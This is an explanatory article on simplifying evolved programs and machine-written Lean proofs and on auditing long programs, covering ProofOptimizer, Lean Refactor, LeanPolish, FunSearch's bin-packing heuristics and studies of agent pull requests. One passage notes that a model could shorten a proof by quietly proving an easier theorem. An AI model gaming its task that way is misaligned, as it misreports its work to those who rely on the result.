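Chen and colleagues used a second technique to recognise programs that do the same calculation. It assigns a number to every input and function, then computes each result's number from the numbers of the function and its arguments. Two programs whose outputs have the same number do the same calculation, even if one has extra statements or different variable names. About 89% of programs matched one that the search had already scored, which cut the computation needed for the search roughly tenfold.

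The same numbers could reveal repeated calculations within one program. But they would not match 3 × x with x + x + x, which reach the same result by different calculations. Banzhaf and Bakurov catch such cases by comparing outputs instead. Their method works on trees:

1. Record the output of every subtree on all the training cases. The search computes these values anyway when it scores the program.
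2. Compare every pair of subtrees, and list the pairs whose outputs match.
3. Take the largest subtree on the list and replace it with the smallest one that matches it.
4. Remove the replaced subtree and everything inside it from the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

Starting with the largest subtree saves work because one replacement can remove many smaller redundancies. The two matching subtrees can also be on different branches, where a rule that simplifies one expression at a time would never compare them.

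Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the method on five prediction problems, with 30 runs of 100 generations and no limit on tree depth. When they required the outputs to agree to five decimal places, the reduced trees were two to three times smaller than the originals on average. The reduced trees also grew during the runs, though much more slowly.

### Accepting small differences

To shorten trees further, Banzhaf and Bakurov also merged subtrees whose outputs were close but not identical, with the tolerance set at 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20%. A tolerance of 20% means ranking all pairs of subtrees in a tree by how much their outputs differ, then treating the closest 20% of pairs as equivalent, however large those differences are. The same setting could therefore barely affect one tree but greatly change another whose subtrees all have very different outputs.

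The approximate versions were 10 to 20 times smaller than the originals. Higher tolerances produced smaller trees, whose predictions differed more from those of the original. The population's average error fell on both training and test data, perhaps because simplification removed extreme predictions from poor programs. But the best programs got worse, and at high tolerances the best error hardly improved during a run. The effect on the best programs matters more here, since people normally want to keep the best program.

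A small increase in tolerance can remove nearly all of a program. In a run on data about concrete, the best tree contained a branch multiplied by zero. Exact simplification removed that branch, and a tolerance of 2.5% gave the same tree. At 5%, 10% and 20%, only a single node remained, which Banzhaf and Bakurov considered of little use. It is therefore worth trying several tolerances and plotting error against size, instead of choosing one tolerance in advance.

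A small change to one part of a program can also change its output a lot. For example, x + y is almost the same as x when y is tiny, but replacing x + y with x in 1,000 × ((x + y) − x) changes the result from 1,000y to zero. As with clean-ups by a language model, the limit should therefore apply to the whole program's total error, measured after each replacement.

### Machine-written proofs

Step 4 is much easier when the program is a formal proof. In Lean, a proof is a program that establishes a stated theorem, and Lean checks every step. Any proof it accepts is as valid as any other proof of the same theorem, so a shortened version needs no test cases. A language model can propose drastic cuts, and Lean will reject any that break the proof.

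Proofs written by AI systems can leave plenty to cut. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its training rewarded finished proofs and used a formatting penalty to encourage lemmas (intermediate results), but did not penalize length. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's proof of the first problem, completed after the contest, ran to 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long, in characters, as the same proof in ordinary mathematical language.

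Gu and colleagues' system, ProofOptimizer, starts with a linter, a tool that finds faults without a language model. The linter removes tactics (the commands that make up a Lean proof) that don't change the proof's state. On proofs by another model, Goedel-Prover-V2, the linter cut the average length from 334 tokens to 302 on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 1,359 on PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems.

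The next stage uses a language model with 7 billion parameters. No large collection of long proofs paired with short ones existed, so Gu and colleagues had the model generate the pairs. They started with 145,000 machine-written proofs and asked the model for four shorter versions of each. They kept the versions that Lean verified, and trained the model on the shortest if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. The shortened proofs were the starting point for the next round, for three rounds in all.

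They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the fraction of the proof it removed. With one attempt per proof, this version cut miniF2F proofs by 63.6% after linting, compared with 49.0% for the first version. With 32 attempts, the first version was slightly ahead (72.3% against 70.9%) because its attempts were more varied.

Variety matters because the final stage is a search. The model writes 64 shorter versions of a proof, Lean checks them, and the model then tries to shorten the shortest valid one. After six rounds of this and two more with 1,024 versions each, average length had fallen to 75 tokens on miniF2F and 811 on PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench.

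Gu and colleagues also tried repairing failed attempts with a larger model. This worked less well than sampling again, because the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals. On miniF2F, only 4.8% of them were shorter than the best version already found, even after linting.

Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs were harder to shorten. The proof of the first problem fell from 36,478 tokens to 20,506 (44%), and the three others that Gu and colleagues tried fell by 50% to 54%. Shortening each one took about 3,000 hours on a high-end chip. The shortening system worked on each lemma's proof separately and kept every lemma's statement, so it could not merge lemmas or find a simpler overall argument. The first proof still has its 80 lemmas and theorems, so understanding it still takes a lot of reading.

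### How far the reductions are comparable

Two papers report results on the same benchmarks. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an existing model a searchable collection of 9,237 shortening strategies, each with instructions and an example, rather than training a model to rewrite proofs. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) uses fixed rules. It tries 15 standard tactics in place of each step that completes a goal, merges near-duplicate facts, and deletes facts and commands that the proof never uses.

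| | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor | LeanPolish, repeated until nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 87.9% | 88.4% | 27.5% |
| PutnamBench | 57.2% | 70.4% | 16.1% |
| What the figure is | Average of each proof's reduction | Average of each proof's reduction | Share of all tokens removed |
| Proofs | 194 and 75 | The same 194 and 75 | A different 351 and 19 |
| Method | Trained 7-billion-parameter model, up to 2,432 attempts per proof | Gemini 3 Flash, 30 calls per proof | Fixed rules |

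Lean Refactor and ProofOptimizer started from identical proofs, so their results can be fairly compared as those of complete systems. Their models and budgets differ, which prevents a fair test of the methods themselves. When Lean Refactor used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its reduction on PutnamBench was 51.4%, below ProofOptimizer's.

LeanPolish's figures are not directly comparable with either. If one proof shrinks from 10 tokens to 1 and another from 1,000 to 700, the average reduction is 60%, but the share of all tokens removed is only 31%. Measured as a share of all tokens, ProofOptimizer's reductions are about 78% and 45%. These are closer to LeanPolish's figures, but most of the gap remains, and some of what remains may be due to the different proofs.

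LeanPolish's results show that repeating the steps helps. A single pass removed 19.7% of tokens on miniF2F and 6.1% on PutnamBench. Some of the PutnamBench gain from repetition came from avoiding time limits, since a rerun on a less busy machine removed 11.9% in one pass. Rules and models can also find different cuts. Alternating LeanPolish with a trained model raised the PutnamBench reduction to 20.3%. Merging near-duplicate facts made up only 0.8% of the edits and produced no measurable saving.

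The same rules removed only 0.27% of tokens from a sample of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people write and review. They removed 1.3% from a newer prover's solutions to the 2025 Putnam contest and 2.6% from those of Seed-Prover's successor. Simple redundancy therefore varies greatly between provers. These figures are lower bounds on the excess, because fixed rules cannot replace a proof's argument with a different, shorter one.

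### What can go wrong

The most serious risk in shortening an ordinary program is removing code that seemed redundant on the training inputs but matters on others. For example, if the training inputs are all positive, a method that compares outputs will treat x and |x| as equivalent. Checking for this requires no new correct answers, because the original program's outputs serve as the reference. Someone can run both versions on thousands of new inputs, including zero, negative numbers and extreme values, and look for any disagreement. If there are few possible inputs, as in the 64-case multiplexer, it is better to check them all.

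Lean proofs avoid this risk only if the theorem stays the same. A model could shorten a proof by proving an easier theorem instead, so Gu and colleagues used a separate tool to confirm that each shortened Olympiad proof still matched the original specification.

A shorter version can also explain less. In one miniF2F problem, the task is to prove from three equations that the product of a, b and c is −56. The original 214-token proof works out that a is −4, b is 2 and c is 7, then multiplies them. ProofOptimizer's 11-token version establishes that a is −4 and leaves the rest to an automatic tactic, so a reader never sees the values of b and c. Bourigault does not claim that LeanPolish's output is easier to read, and whether shorter programs are easier to understand is a question for the audit.

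LeanPolish has a filter against this kind of cut. It won't use a general automatic tactic to replace a single step that names a particular lemma or gives an explicit argument, even if Lean accepts the change. A language model trained on LeanPolish's edits did not reliably learn this rule. On one set of proofs, 526 of the model's 753 accepted edits that used LeanPolish's standard tactics broke it. Enforcing the rule on the model's edits lowered the total reduction from 3.65% to 2.38%, so over a third of the original reduction came from hiding steps behind automatic tactics.

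The work hidden in a short proof also takes computing time. When Lean Refactor optimised only for length, the average time to check a miniF2F proof roughly doubled, because a few short proofs used very slow tactics. When it favoured strategies that had saved time before, checking time fell by 30%. Gu and colleagues likewise found short proofs that replaced a quick argument with a brute-force search through cases.

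A single library call can also replace a hundred lines, but the reader then has to understand or trust the library. Lu and colleagues counted the library and project results that each proof relied on, and found that the count fell in 42% to 67% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They take this as evidence of real simplification, which is reasonable for those proofs, but in the others the count stayed the same or rose. *ImProver 2* (2026) treats dependency and modularity as separate goals alongside length, which makes such trade-offs visible.

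Library changes can also break proofs. Of 194 miniF2F proofs written for one version of Lean, 140 still passed ten releases later in their original form, and 166 did in the form shortened by Lean Refactor. On PutnamBench, however, the originals lasted better. Anyone who shortens a program that has to keep working should therefore record its library calls and running time as well as its length, and keep the original for comparison when the library changes.

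## Auditing a program that has grown

A program may still be long after every safe cut, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it. An auditor needs to find out which code can run, on which inputs that code changes the result, and whether anyone can predict what the program will do. These questions need separate checks because code can run constantly without changing the result, and a person can follow every line and still be unable to predict what the program will do.

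### Code that runs but decides nothing

FunSearch produced a well-known program, labelled c12, for online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be placed in as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. The program evolved on items of size 20 to 100, which it packed into bins of capacity 150. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if there is a tie.

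| Space that would remain | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out that the ten lines of code for spaces of 8 to 20 are never useful in practice. An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it, which scores 0.99. A bin with 8 to 20 units left can never score higher. The ten lines still run whenever the program evaluates such a bin, so a coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test, would report them as used.

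If we delete those lines, a space of 8 to 20 gets the score for 21, which is 0.98. The full and shortened programs then pack every sequence of items between 20 and 100 identically, so no test in that range would show a difference. But suppose an item of size 10 is followed by one of size 130. The second item would leave 10 units in the first bin or 20 in a new one. The full program scores these options 0.95 and 0.98, so it opens a second bin. The shortened program scores both 0.98 and uses the first.

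Here the deletion happens to save a bin, but the tests did not show this. In another program, the inactive lines could be a safeguard against rare inputs, or a fault that appears only on those inputs. An auditor who finds inactive code should work out which inputs would make it matter, then check whether they could occur in use. If they can't, or if a check at the start rejects them, deleting the code is safe.

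### Checking every input or only a sample

Some programs have so few possible inputs that an auditor can try them all. The 6-multiplexer has 64, and running a tree on all of them shows exactly what the tree does, even if it has a million nodes. This works because the operations in Langdon's trees have no side effects, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. A program with memory would have to be tested on every input in every state it could be in. The number of inputs also rises quickly, to 2,048 for the next larger multiplexer, then about a million, then about 137 billion.

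Formulas that take real numbers rule out this approach. Nguyen 7, one of the test problems in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020), has one input variable and 20 data points. A computer's standard 64-bit format has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ different numbers between 0 and 2 alone. If a branch matters on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays inactive in n independent random tests is

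    (1 − p)^n

A branch that matters on 10% of inputs has a 12% chance of going unnoticed in 20 random tests. An auditor needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of triggering a branch that matters on one input in a thousand. The test inputs should be ones the search never used, and they have to cover the conditions of actual use. Tests using only random items with sizes between 20 and 100 would miss the difference between the two bin-packing programs, however many items were tested.

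A deliberate search for failures can find more of them than random testing. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language model agents to look for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it started from. It runs both programs on the same input and compares their results, running time and memory use. Across 30 evolved programs, it found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of worse solutions.

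One task was to distribute language models across a cluster of GPUs. The human-written program had 45 lines and put each model on the GPU with the lowest current load. Two evolved versions, with 66 and 456 lines, scored higher on the benchmark, but both were slower and gave worse placements on some other workloads. The 66-line version rescans all the other GPUs for each GPU it considers. With 50 models and 100 GPUs, that raises the number of checks from about 5,000 to about 500,000. A reviewer who judged risk by length would have missed this problem in the shorter version.

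Warnings in the prompt did not prevent such weaknesses. Penalising them during the search removed them from the final programs, but it also reduced the benchmark gains, in some cases bringing performance almost down to that of the human-written program.

### Are smaller programs easier to understand?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a formula. In the first three, the formula used either two or eight features of an apartment, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so they differed mainly in what people saw.

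People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, and those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, which supports the claim that smaller is more interpretable. But people followed the small, visible formula's predictions no more closely than those of the large, hidden one, although following them would have improved their estimates.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the formula, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except when participants were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues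 suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. The number of features had no strong effect on catching mistakes.

The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, which is not what an auditor does. The researchers came closer to auditing when they designed the unusual apartments. They read the coefficients and noticed how much the formula added for a bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. Readable code can therefore help someone find inputs that break a program, even if it does not help everyday users notice mistakes.

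Virgolin and colleagues studied which features make a formula hard to understand. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, who had to estimate a formula's output or describe its behaviour, for example by judging whether it was always defined. For each type of formula, they multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence, then fitted this equation to the results:

    score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations
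            − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations
            − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and the last term counts how often one is directly inside another. If sin(cos(x)) counts as one such case, it has three nodes and scores 66.2. A formula made of 14 additions and multiplications has 29 nodes and scores 66.3. By this measure, the two are about equally hard to understand, although the second is almost ten times as long.

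The equation is only a rough guide, explaining about half of the variation in 73 data points. The survey behind it used small formulas, so it provides little evidence about programs with thousands of nodes. Virgolin and colleagues capped later searches at 100 nodes because they considered anything longer impossible to interpret. Those searches used the equation in place of a size penalty. On all but one problem, their most accurate formulas fitted the training data better than those from searches that minimised size. The formulas found with the equation were often longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations. Virgolin and colleagues judged them about as readable or more readable, but did not test this on people.

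Evolved code can also be short and opaque. FunSearch's c14, another bin-packing program, is only a few lines long. It calculates a score for each bin from powers of the item size and the free space, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code what this would do, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of a standard rule. c14 tended to open a new bin when the standard rule's choice would leave less than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They found c12 much easier to interpret, although it has 25 lines.

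### How people and models review machine-written code

Auditing an established codebase mostly means reviewing pull requests, which developers and agents propose and maintainers merge or reject. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that larger changes by agents were less likely to be merged, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, maintainers more often merged fixes that removed code than fixes that added machinery. The project's past treatment of agents' changes was an even stronger predictor of whether a fix was merged.

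However, a merge does not show that anyone understood the change. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in one dataset were merged within six minutes of creation. Developers may have read some of this code carefully before opening the pull request, but software merges some changes automatically, so it is unsafe to assume that a second person has checked merged code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) warns that letting the same person or agent both write and merge a change may limit independent oversight.

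Reviewers may also overlook redundancy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared each new function in 617 pull requests with the project's existing functions, using a model that can detect similar behaviour even when the text differs. They recorded the closest match in each pull request. On a scale where 1 means identical, these matches averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Yet in a larger set of Python projects, reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive on agents' code than on human code.

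Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that redundancy is hard to notice in code that looks plausible. The evidence is indirect, because a reviewer can notice a duplicate and politely ask for its removal. The redundancy scores also come from a single project.

Finding a duplicate requires knowledge of code outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item that the change did not touch. The true share is probably higher, because the detection method misses many references. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, and the pattern was similar for human pull requests. Reviewers therefore seem to need to explain more existing code as a codebase grows.

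Automated reviewers may not solve the problem of auditing a program that has grown. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five models review 150 code changes with known bugs. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.657 on changes under 10 lines but 0.043 on changes over 150 lines.

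That drop may have little to do with length. The researchers inserted the bugs in 100 of the changes, all 40 lines or shorter. The other 50 changes came from real projects and had a median length of 117 lines. At most two of the real changes were in the groups under 50 lines, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from the difference between artificial and real bugs.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used only real pull requests, 350 in all. When eight models were given just the changed code, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. They did worse with more context, and all eight did better with a short summary than with a longer prompt with extra details about the code. The models in both studies date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

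### Whether anyone has to read the code

One can reasonably argue that auditors should worry less about size. As described earlier, developers understood long, regular functions better than short, irregular ones, and c12 is clearer than the much shorter c14. A reader can check a long program one part at a time if its parts work independently. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true even if nobody reads the proof.

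Even when a program has a proof, someone still has to read the theorem. Suppose the theorem for a sorting program is "the output is always in ascending order". A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this. The theorem must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Conventions can cause similar problems. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks familiar may mean something else. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it is true but applies to no real case.

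Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, which may run to thousands of lines. The auditor also has to read the definitions that the statement uses and check which axioms the proof relies on. Lean can list the axioms automatically.

Certification also doesn't explain why a program works. A formal proof that c12 never overfills a bin, for example, would have revealed none of what Herrmann and Pallez learned about the bin-packing programs. Once they understood the programs, they replaced them with a two-threshold rule. An item goes into the bin it fits best if the remaining space would be small enough. Otherwise, it goes into a bin that would still have plenty of space, or into a new bin if there isn't one. With thresholds of 5 and 24, this rule did 0.71% better than c12 on average on the kind of items c12 had evolved for. Finding new thresholds for other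 kinds of items takes only minutes on a laptop. They also found that c12 does worse than choosing the tightest fit when there are fewer than 90 items.

### Using a program's history

Following a program's changes can be easier than reading the final version, especially since the best programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' records were typically only four to six edits from the start. If an edit added 50 lines and the score rose, the edit's description may explain what those lines are for. If the score did not change, the lines are good candidates for a deletion test. The record is not conclusive, because one edit can add both useful and useless code.

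Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro to make this history easier to explore. It displays an evolutionary run as a tree of programs and traces the path from the first program to any later one. By default, it flags programs that score at least 15% better than their parents. Users can compare two versions side by side, and a language model explains the code and annotates particular lines.

Twelve people tried both EvoMaestro and an existing interface on runs of about 50 programs. With EvoMaestro, they reported a lower mental workload and rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for the existing interface. The study did not measure how accurately they understood the programs. Liang and colleagues warn that the model's explanations can be plausible but wrong, so an auditor should check them by running the code.

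In a longer demonstration, one of EvoMaestro's co-authors used it for about 16 hours over seven days. The co-author noticed that the best program used at most 20 of its permitted 50 seconds, and asked the model to keep searching until the time ran out. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The co-author also stopped one line of descent because they judged that it had added too much complexity for marginal gains.

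Readable code can help a discovered program reach production. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), Google's system for assigning computing jobs to machines uses a rule found by AlphaEvolve across the whole fleet. AlphaEvolve's developers said they chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. Their account does not show whether they would have chosen it for readability alone.

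### An audit checklist

1. Write down the range of inputs the program will receive in use, and mark any part of that range that the tests do not cover.
2. If there are few enough inputs, run them all. If the program has memory, include every state it can be in.
3. Otherwise, record which lines run, then change or remove them to see which ones affect the result. Use inputs that played no part in the search.
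4. For each piece of inactive code, work out what input would make it matter. Test that input, or add a check that rejects it.
5. Compare the program with a simpler one on unusual and very large inputs. Record running time, memory use and failures as well as the quality of the results.
6. Ask someone who did not build the program to predict its output on several new inputs, including odd ones, before running it. If the predictions are poor, nobody should describe the program as understood, however short it is.
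7. Trace large or puzzling blocks to the edits that added them, and check whether the score improved.
8. For a change by a coding agent, search the whole codebase for existing code that does the same job. Ask for smaller changes if the reviewer can't explain the whole of one, and have someone other than the person who requested it approve the merge.
9. For a formal proof, read the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. Try the statement on a simple case, and on a useless program that ought to fail it.
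10. List the code whose purpose is still unknown, along with the inputs on which nobody has tested it. Whoever approves the program should see that list first.
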